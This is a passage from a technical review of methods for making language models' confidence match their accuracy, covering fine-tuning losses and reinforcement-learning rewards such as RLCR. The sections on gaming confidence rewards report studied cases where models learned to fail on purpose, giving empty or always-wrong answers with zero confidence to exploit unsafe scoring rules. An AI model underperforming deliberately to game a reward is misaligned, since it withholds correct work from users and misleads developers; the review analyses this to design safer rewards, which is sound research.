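The boundary holds by definition, but it only matters if some model lies above it. If a network could represent every probability distribution, no model would, because correcting a more accurate model's confidences with a lookup table would calibrate it without lowering its accuracy. The non-calibratable regime therefore reflects the limits of a particular network and training procedure, and doesn't show that calibration and accuracy conflict in general. Xiao and colleagues don't say how to find a* for a real architecture.

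They infer that a model has crossed the boundary when it gets much more accurate and its calibration worsens. To move a model across the boundary, they changed the loss so that the model also learns to predict the text of the questions. They then brought back the calibration penalty and called the method regularized CFT (RCFT). In each epoch, RCFT sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, computes the share of right answers in each bin, and adds a squared-error penalty that pulls the top option's probability towards that share.

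RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points over the original models, to between 60.2 and 85.1 per cent, with an ECE of 0.05 to 0.10. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark outside the training data, it was about as accurate as plain CFT, so most of the gain was specific to the training benchmarks. Training with the same loss but without the penalty gave 90 per cent accuracy and poor calibration. If that run used one of the same models and the same test questions, the penalty lowered accuracy by at least about 5 points. Training with the penalty alone left the model guessing at random, with 25 per cent accuracy and an ECE near zero.

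The main comparison applies temperature scaling only to the original models. Applying it to the 90 per cent model would have been a good test of the theory, because it might have fixed the calibration without reducing accuracy.

### Why familiar facts breed overconfidence

Supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration in CFT but damages it when pushed further. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trace part of the damage to training on facts that the model already knows. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of known questions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on OpenBookQA and on other benchmarks, and even a share of one in five was enough to harm it.

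When the model was trained on questions it already knew, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing because higher confidence still reduced the loss, −log p. Once the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8, it has nothing left to learn about that question, yet raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.01. Near-certainty is justified on these questions, since the model gets nearly all of them right, but it carries over to test questions that the model doesn't know. When the model was trained on unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.77 after training on known questions).

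Deleting the known questions isn't a reliable cure. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one benchmark and worsened on OpenBookQA. Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the data but changes the loss:

loss = −log p + I · α · (calibration penalty)

Here α is the weight of the penalty, and I is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one. The training program counts a question as known if its loss is below a threshold, which it resets during training. This test gave the same result as sampling several answers, a slower method, for about 99 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 84 per cent of open-ended ones. The penalty can be label smoothing or another standard term that discourages extreme confidence.

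For Llama3-8B on multiple-choice tasks, CogCalib cut ECE by 65 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning and by 56 per cent compared with temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues report that it maintained performance across seven tasks and three model families. As models learn more in pretraining, more of any fine-tuning set will be familiar to them, so the overconfidence caused by fine-tuning on familiar data should grow.

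### A calibration term inside preference training

CATTO works during preference training instead of after it. For every token it compares the model's confidence c in its top choice with an estimate z of whether that choice is right:

z = σ(p_right − p_rival)
penalty = z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. p_right is the probability of the token in the training example, and p_rival is the highest probability of any other token. The total loss is the DPO loss plus λ times the average penalty on the chosen response and on the rejected one. For the rejected response, 1 − z replaces z.

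Parikh and colleagues justify this penalty by proving that it would never be smaller than ECE if true correctness replaced z. But it isn't a proper scoring rule. If z is 0.7, the penalty is 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1 rather than at 0.7, so it can encourage overconfidence on chosen responses. On rejected responses, the reversed target lowers confidence wherever the model favours the rejected token, which probably accounts for most of the benefit.

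They tested it on Qwen3-4B with five datasets, including SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best response. Compared with plain DPO, it raised accuracy on SNLI from 75.4 to 78.5 per cent and lowered ECE from 0.267 to 0.191. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 65.4 to 64.1 per cent and ECE fell from 0.194 to 0.151. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 3.16 points, but that is the gain on SNLI alone. The average gain over all five datasets is 0.5 points. Average ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.212, so most of the error remained.

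The supervised model already had an average ECE of 0.251 before DPO, so DPO did not cause that error. Temperature scaling lowered the supervised model's ECE only to 0.242, a far smaller drop than in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, so CATTO was compared with a weak version of the standard baseline.

Parikh and colleagues also tried binary cross-entropy, a proper loss, with the same estimate z. It lowered ECE slightly less than CATTO did on all five datasets and reduced accuracy by 5.2 points on RewardBench 2. The drop is probably due to z. Since two probabilities differ by at most 1, z always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and a proper loss then pulls confidence down towards 0.73 even when certainty is justified. They also applied RCFT to the DPO model, which left accuracy almost unchanged on three datasets and reduced it by 0.9 and 3.2 points on the other two. Because this model had already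 had supervised training on the same tasks, the result suggests that the accuracy gain of about 20 points in Xiao and colleagues' study came from training on the benchmarks rather than from the calibration method.

Better confidence estimates can also be used to raise accuracy. Parikh and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and kept the one with the highest confidence. This raised SNLI accuracy from 78.5 to 82.8 per cent with CATTO, but lowered it from 75.4 to 68.5 per cent with plain DPO. The method requires generating eight times as many answers, and it depends on correct answers tending to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, which a low ECE alone doesn't ensure.

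When the models were trained on MMLU instead, CATTO had a lower ECE than DPO on all five datasets, and accuracy changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points. However, accuracy on SNLI and the similar but harder ANLI was below 40 per cent with or without CATTO. Both tasks have three possible labels, so the models were doing little better than guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall.

### A margin-based loss

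CalMO, a loss proposed by Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, aims at the margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any other class. The idea is that a network should keep a good margin even when its input changes slightly. With m for the smallest margin within a small distance of the input and K for the number of classes, they prove that

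ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of exp(−m)

CalMO adds two terms to the usual loss. One penalizes any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on a version altered to confuse the network. The other penalizes the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, so it also encourages continuity.

The experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on ten classes of photographs, and did not include a language model. With the optimiser Muon, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 81.7 per cent and ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 80.1 per cent and ECE fell from 0.081 to 0.056. Both changes were tiny with SAM, an optimiser that already favours smooth solutions, as accuracy rose from 85.0 to 85.2 per cent and ECE fell from 0.020 to 0.017.

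The theorem can't explain these results. Every wrong answer has a negative margin and contributes more than 1 to the average, so with ten classes and 20 per cent errors the bound is at least 1.8, while ECE cannot exceed 1. Morosini and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. CalMO's accuracy gains show that regularization helped this classifier within a limit of 10,000 steps, but it is unknown whether they would carry over to a language model.

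### Calibrating outputs instead of confidence

Calibration can also concern how often a model produces each output. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the target is the frequencies in ordinary text, but it can instead be an intended distribution. For example, a model asked to toss a coin should answer "heads" about half the time, so a model that always answers "heads" is miscalibrated even though each answer is acceptable on its own. A model can match the intended distribution and still be overconfident about its answers to factual questions.

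Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw random numbers from named distributions. Their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, has two variants. The soft-target variant uses the ideal probability of every next token as the training target. If a whole number from 1 to 10 is drawn uniformly and each digit is one token, the first token should be "1" 20 per cent of the time, because both 1 and 10 begin with it. A "0" should follow in half of those cases. The hard-target variant draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. It takes about ten times as many training steps as the soft-target variant.

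Both variants reduced the distance between the model's samples and the target distribution, typically by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution the models had not trained on. Soft-target training also made answers to ordinary-language requests more varied. When asked repeatedly for things like a random city or animal, the original Qwen3-14B gave distinct answers in 11 per cent of cases, and the soft-target version in 49 per cent.

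Under each variant, nine of the 12 models got worse at other abilities, as measured by a combined score from five short benchmarks. The average score fell 3.3 points with soft targets and 1.4 with hard targets, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B lost 13.1 and 7.4 points respectively. Scores fell most consistently on arithmetic word problems. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-14B gained about 4 points with either type of target. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the pattern across models is more reliable than any single figure.

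Baldelli and colleagues suspect that the models learned to answer briefly, because all the training examples were numbers without reasoning. The models largely kept their ability to predict ordinary text, which fits that explanation. A control group trained on equally short answers with no distribution to match would show how much of the loss comes from calibration itself.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, limit the damage by keeping the new model p close to the original. For a measurable feature h of the output and a target average h*, their relax loss is

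‖average of h under p − h*‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ original)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. A small λ favours the target and a large one favours the original model. Their reward loss first estimates the distribution that meets the target with the smallest change, then trains the model towards it by reinforcement learning.

In one example, only 18 per cent of the children's stories that Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote about a lawyer had a female lawyer, and the target was 50 per cent. If every story has either a female or a male lawyer, the smallest change to the model that meets the target makes each story with a female lawyer about 4.6 times as probable relative to each story with a male one. Stories within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence is only about 0.26 for a whole story. A constraint on one feature can therefore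 leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged.

Both losses reduced the imbalance, and the relax loss reduced it more. Of six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. To judge whether training had harmed the model, Smith and colleagues measured its distance from the original model and examined example stories, which showed no decline in quality. They did not use accuracy on questions as a measure. In other kinds of model, calibration visibly harmed the output. An image generator calibrated to produce six wild animals equally often sometimes blended them, and about 8 per cent of its images showed some other animal.

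### Accuracy changes by baseline

Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, and ranges run over the models, datasets or optimisers tested.

| Method | Tested on | Baseline | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, top answer always chosen | Any classifier | Same model, unscaled | 0 by construction |
| Temperature scaling, not greedy (Parikh and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, five datasets | Same SFT model, decoded greedily | −2.8 to +2.0 |
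| Soft calibration loss (Karandikar and colleagues) | Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary cross-entropy training | −0.7% (relative) |
| CFT (Xiao and colleagues) | Four models, 7–8 billion parameters | Preference-trained model before fine-tuning | +1.4 to +4.0 |
| CFT | Same | Fine-tuning with label smoothing | −2.0 to +0.4 |
| RCFT | Same | Preference-trained model before fine-tuning | +16.7 to +23.0 |
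| RCFT | Model not specified | Same loss without the calibration penalty | About −5 or worse |
| CATTO (Parikh and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, five datasets | Plain DPO | −1.3 to +3.2 |
| CalMO (Morosini and colleagues) | Image classifier, four optimisers | Cross-entropy with the same optimiser | +0.2 to +4.9 |
| Calibration Fine-Tuning, soft targets (Baldelli and colleagues) | 12 models, combined benchmark score | Original model | −13.1 to +3.7 |
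| Calibration Fine-Tuning, hard targets | Same | Original model | −7.4 to +4.0 |

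## Which rewards make a model both accurate and honest about its confidence?

The 0-or-1 reward in RLVR ignores confidence, so a developer who wants a model to report its confidence honestly has to score that too. But rules for scoring confidence come from fields such as weather forecasting, where the forecaster can't affect the outcome, whereas a language model can answer wrongly on purpose. Under some rewards, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt at a hard question, and training can then destroy accuracy.

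### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence q. As described earlier, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

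Their theorem follows from the last expression. For a given answer, only the second term depends on q. It is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states 0.7, and 0.45 if it states 0.9. An answer with a 30 per cent chance has an expected reward of at most 0.09.

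Improving accuracy always raises the expected reward, but by less on hard questions. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the 0-or-1 reward of ordinary RLVR, each step adds 0.1.

### How a model can game a confidence reward

If a developer drops the correctness reward and keeps only the Brier term, the model is still rewarded for stating its confidence honestly, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it is no longer rewarded for being right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is −0.21 for an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be correct and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

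Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always fix this. The table gives the expected reward of a model that states its true probability. The log score in the last row adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and is also a proper scoring rule.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Correctness with Brier term (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1 |
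| Brier term only | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness with double Brier term | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Correctness with log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 1 |

With a double Brier term, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more reward than any honest attempt with less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. With the log score, the break-even point is about 65 per cent.

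The cause is easiest to see at zero confidence (q = 0). Raising p slightly shifts probability from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one, so the expected reward rises with p only if the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. Under RLCR, both rewards are 0 at q = 0. Under the double Brier term, the reward is −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the log score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as q approaches 0.

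Damani and colleagues prove this for any proper scoring rule S, where S(q, 1) is the penalty at confidence q if the answer is right and S(q, 0) the penalty if it is wrong. A correctness reward of λ is large enough if

S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q

For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR puts as much weight on calibration, relative to correctness, as is safe. For the log score, the left-hand side has no upper limit, so no finite correctness reward is enough.

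They tested the prediction on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report a confidence of 0. Trained with RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4 per cent of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the log score instead, it answered −1 on nearly every task, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration.

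Training with the Brier term alone caused the same problem on real questions. Damani and colleagues took an RLVR model that scored 63 per cent on HotpotQA and trained it further for calibration only. It began giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the words of the analysis and the confidence, not to the reasoning or answer, accuracy was 62.0 per cent and ECE was 0.08.

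A model may not learn to exploit a loophole in its reward. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with correctness and the log score reached 59.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.1 for RLCR, and showed no sign of deliberate failure.

### RLCR against ordinary RLVR

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. High confidence would therefore be a mistake on many of the questions. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models, and also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math. Each cell shows the result for RLVR, then for RLCR.

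| Model and training data | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7%, 61.3% | 0.38, 0.09 | 50.8%, 49.3% | 0.48, 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7%, 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 | 65.5%, 65.6% | 0.29, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 |

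In the training domain, RLCR was less accurate in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, so chance could explain any one of its differences, though all four are in the same direction. In other domains, the differences range from −1.6 to +2.3 points. The other models did not show the 2.3-point gain in the first row, which had looked like an added benefit of training for calibration.

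The drop in ECE is large everywhere, but RLVR is a weak baseline for it. Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for a confidence number after its answer, but had not trained it to give one. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, and this classifier is a stronger baseline. On HotpotQA it came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.03 and 0.69. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR needs only one model, and its advantage was clearer outside the training domain, where its AUROC after training on HotpotQA was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier.

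Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and the average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR still had an ECE of about 0.2 in other domains. Averages over datasets can also mislead. The RLVR model gave confidences of 85 to 100 per cent on almost every question, and it looked well calibrated on the everyday reasoning questions in CommonsenseQA only because it got about 90 per cent of them right.

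On mathematics, the model's analyses of its own uncertainty were generic, so Damani and colleagues tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. They took 500 of the base model's solutions and had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write a critique of each. With this warm-up, RLCR produced its best calibration on mathematics (an ECE of 0.08), but accuracy in other domains dropped to 43.8 per cent, as mentioned earlier.

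Much of that loss was a formatting fault. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a line to the prompt that warned it not to put numbers there for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8 per cent. This is still 2.7 points below RLVR, perhaps partly because the model lost knowledge or skill during the warm-up.

### Several answers at once

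The theorem treats each answer separately, so it doesn't ensure that a model's confidences are consistent with one another. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but were often higher on other datasets, so the model was overconfident in answers that contradicted one another.

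Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, each answer's calibration term has a third of the weight it has in RLCR, which is well within the safe range. When only one answer can be right, a separate formatting reward enforces a limit of 1 on the sum of the confidences.

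When the models gave a single answer, RLCR's accuracy was 55 per cent against RLVR's 50 on medical diagnosis, 17 against 19 on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and 27 against 29 on short programming tasks. When they listed several answers, first-answer accuracy on the same three tasks was 43 per cent against 42, 19 against 19, and 48 against 49. Asking for several answers changed accuracy more than the calibration reward did, lowering RLCR's first-answer accuracy on diagnosis by 12 points and raising it on programming by 21.

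### The full family of safe rewards

RLCR adds a fixed bonus for a right answer to a scoring rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, allow the reward to be any smooth function f(q) for a right answer and any smooth function g(q) for a wrong one. They show that neither dishonest confidence nor deliberate failure can pay if and only if three conditions hold:

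- f never falls, and g never rises, as q increases.
- At every q, q · f′(q) = −(1 − q) · g′(q).
- As q approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

The second condition makes honesty optimal. Suppose the model is right with probability q and states confidence q. If it raises that confidence slightly, its reward rises by f′(q) per unit of confidence when it is right and falls by −g′(q) when it is wrong. The expected gain and loss must cancel. For RLCR, f′ is 2(1 − q) and g′ is −2q, so both the expected gain and the expected loss are 2q(1 − q). The third condition rules out deliberate failure. It only needs to be checked near zero confidence, because f can only rise and g can only fall as confidence increases.

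A reward for correctness alone meets all three conditions, since f is always 1 and g is always 0. But it meets them only weakly, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. If f strictly increases with q and g strictly decreases, only honest confidence maximizes the expected reward.

The same family of rewards can be built from exam rules. Adam Kalai and co-authors, as Tan and colleagues describe their work, proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold announced in advance. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score for answering is

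p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. A sensible candidate therefore answers when more than t confident and otherwise abstains.

Now imagine many such quizzes on the same question, with thresholds spread between 0 and 1. A model that states confidence 0.6 takes part in every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and abstains from the rest. If w(t) is the weight of the quiz with threshold t, the total reward is

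f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt
g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these integrals are 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which give the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is such a weighted sum of quizzes plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers. The double Brier term fails this condition because its constant for right answers is −1, which is smaller than its constant for wrong answers.

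This explains why a single threshold is a poor way to teach calibration. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentives as a quiz with t = 0.5. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1 per cent, the same as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.31. The reward depends only on whether the model answers, so it can teach the model which side of 50 per cent its confidence lies on and nothing finer. (They measured ECE with a prompt that forbade abstaining, for which the model had not trained.)

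A developer can also create the loophole on purpose. If "I don't know" is scored as a wrong answer with confidence 0, doubling the Brier term makes abstaining the model's best choice whenever its chance of being right is below 50 per cent. Abstaining may be better than guessing if the user is likely to repeat the answer as fact.

### Rewards that lean towards too much or too little confidence

All strictly safe rewards have the same optimum, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a mistake about p. Under RLCR the penalty is (q − p)², so overstating confidence by 0.2 is penalized as much as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues arrange other rewards on a spectrum around RLCR. Rewards at one end give extra weight to quizzes with low thresholds, where wrong answers are penalized lightly, so they penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence. Rewards at the other end give extra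 weight to high thresholds. The most extreme of these, the Brier-log hybrid, weights all thresholds equally, which gives f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q).

For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the losses in expected reward are:

| Reward | Stating 0.5 | Stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One from the overconfident side ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
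| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

In theory the differences between these rewards don't matter, because a perfectly trained model states 0.7 under all three. In practice, models trained by Tan and colleagues tended to be less overconfident the closer their reward was to the underconfident end, and a model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident. This held for most combinations of model and dataset, except Qwen3-4B on a set of hard mathematics problems, where many of its answers were in an invalid format.

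### Gaming on real datasets

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model Damani and colleagues used, with safe and unsafe rewards on four datasets. These included DeepMath-103K (difficult mathematics problems) and their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Same, medium | Same, hard | HotpotQA |
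|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier term only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness with double Brier term | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness with small, clipped log score | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
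| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

The Brier term alone reduced accuracy to about zero on every dataset. The double Brier term did much less harm on average, but its effects varied widely. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost 16 per cent of its right answers on easy questions, 45 per cent on medium ones and 54 per cent on hard ones. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model selectively failed on harder questions, as the theory predicts. In percentage points, though, accuracy fell most on medium questions, by 19 points, compared with 11 on hard ones.

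The other datasets fit that account less well. On DeepMath, the double Brier term reduced accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty. On the hard BigMath problems, where even the correctness-only model was right only a third of the time, accuracy barely changed, although deliberate failure would have increased the reward there too. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will learn to exploit the loophole. This uncertainty makes the loophole more dangerous for developers, because a reward that works on one dataset can ruin accuracy on the next.

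Setting a minimum confidence can make the log score safe. In these experiments the minimum was 1/202, and Tan and colleagues gave the log score a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At the minimum confidence, a right answer then earns 0 and a wrong one slightly less, so the model never gains by answering wrong on purpose. The model trained with this reward was within a point of the correctness-only model in every column of the table.

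RLCR came within about a point on most of the datasets and lost about 2 points on DeepMath. The Brier-log hybrid also meets all the conditions for a safe reward, but it lost 20 points on easy DeepMath problems, 17 on medium ones and 13 on hard ones. This can happen because the proof that such rewards are safe applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

One possible reason is that the rewards differ in how much they favor a right answer over a wrong one. At stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one under RLVR, 2q more under RLCR and −ln(1 − q) more under the hybrid. At a confidence of 0.1, those differences are 1, 0.2 and 0.11. The hybrid also gives a penalty of about 4.3 for a wrong answer at the highest confidence allowed, which creates a strong incentive for a model that starts out overconfident on hard problems to lower its confidence quickly.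 Once its confidence is low, a right answer adds little reward.

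## Why do some experiments lose accuracy when they reward calibration?

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the kind of question used in training. Other researchers who used the method on other tasks reported drops of up to 10 points. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) claims that earlier methods mostly fail to balance accuracy with calibration. But the largest reported drops are averages weighted mostly toward tests of 30 to 45 problems, and part of each drop may come from the prompt rather than the reward.

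### Losses on competition mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about 120 steps on DeepScaleR, which contains about 40,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8 per cent, against 42.5 for plain GRPO and 40.0 for the same GRPO model when the prompt also asked for its confidence. In a separate programming experiment, RLCR scored 26.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench v5, against 32.0 for GRPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that combining correctness and calibration in a single reward, as RLCR does, forces a trade-off between the two.

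The full mathematics results look less one-sided (accuracy in per cent):

| Benchmark | Problems | GRPO | GRPO, asked for confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 45 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Average | | 60.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 |

With the same prompt, RLCR beats GRPO on three of the five benchmarks but trails it by 0.9 points on average. The average gives a 30-problem test as much weight as a 500-problem one. If every problem counts equally, RLCR scores 81.4 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent for GRPO with the confidence prompt and 82.6 per cent for GRPO without it.

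The right baseline would be a GRPO model trained with the confidence prompt but without a calibration reward, and neither GRPO column reports one. RLCR was trained with that prompt, whereas the GRPO model was given it only at test time and might have answered more accurately if it had been trained with it. Without that baseline, we can estimate only that the calibration reward lowered average accuracy in this experiment by about 1 to 4 points.

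The 7.2-point AIME gap is also noisy. It equals about two problems on a 30-problem test, and Ma and colleagues sampled four answers to each problem. Even if all 120 answers per model were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, before counting variation between training runs.

Noise can't explain all of the losses, though. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model at mathematics, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.3 per cent with GRPO and 28.8 per cent with RLCR. That is a difference of 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 3 points on 500 problems. Qwen3-14B lost 2.4 points on the same benchmark and more on the smaller benchmarks.

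### Does the calibration gradient oppose accuracy?

Ma and colleagues explain the losses with a proposition about gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, with average A (the model's accuracy on the question). Let φ be the confidence attached to a response, with average C. The calibration objective is −ℓ(C, A), where ℓ measures the gap between the two averages. The proposition assumes that the model is overconfident (C > A) and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so that the covariance of R and φ is positive. Then

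alignment of the two gradients = −(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ) < 0

Alignment here is an inner product that measures steps by how much they change the model's output probabilities. A negative value means a small step towards better calibration lowers accuracy. The proposed explanation is that an overconfident model has to lower its average confidence, and it can do this by giving confident responses less often. If those responses are right more often than the rest, accuracy falls.

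But the gap between confidence and accuracy can also close from the other side, by raising accuracy. The proof leaves this out, because it differentiates ℓ with respect to C and treats A as fixed, although A depends on the same weights. With ℓ = (C − A)² and both terms included, the alignment is

2(C − A) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

Since R is either 0 or 1, Var(R) is A(1 − A), and Cov(R, φ) is A(1 − A) times the difference between the average confidence of right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so the bracket is never negative, and the conflict disappears. Suppose accuracy is 0.4 and average confidence is 0.9 for right responses and 0.8 for wrong ones. The published formula gives −0.02, and the full one gives +0.19. (Both formulas assume a model flexible enough to adjust the probability of each response separately. A real network is not, so some conflict could remain.)

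RLCR's reward shows the same thing more directly. When an overconfident model states a confidence of 0.9, the Brier term is 0.8 higher for a right response than for a wrong one, and the correctness reward adds to that difference. At confidences below 0.5, the Brier term is higher for wrong responses, but the correctness reward makes up for that.

Even if the proposition held in full, it would not contradict the theorem behind RLCR. The theorem is about where the reward is highest, while the proposition is about the first step from an overconfident starting point. Training can lose some accuracy along the way and still reach a point where accuracy and calibration are both good.

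A more convincing source of trouble is the way GRPO assigns credit. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a response with well-chosen confidence has all its reasoning reinforced too. Take four responses to a hard question:

| Response | Confidence | Advantage, correctness only | RLCR reward | Advantage, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.3 | +1.73 | 0.51 | +1.46 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.01 | +0.38 |
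| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.58 | −0.64 | −0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.58 | −0.64 | −0.92 |

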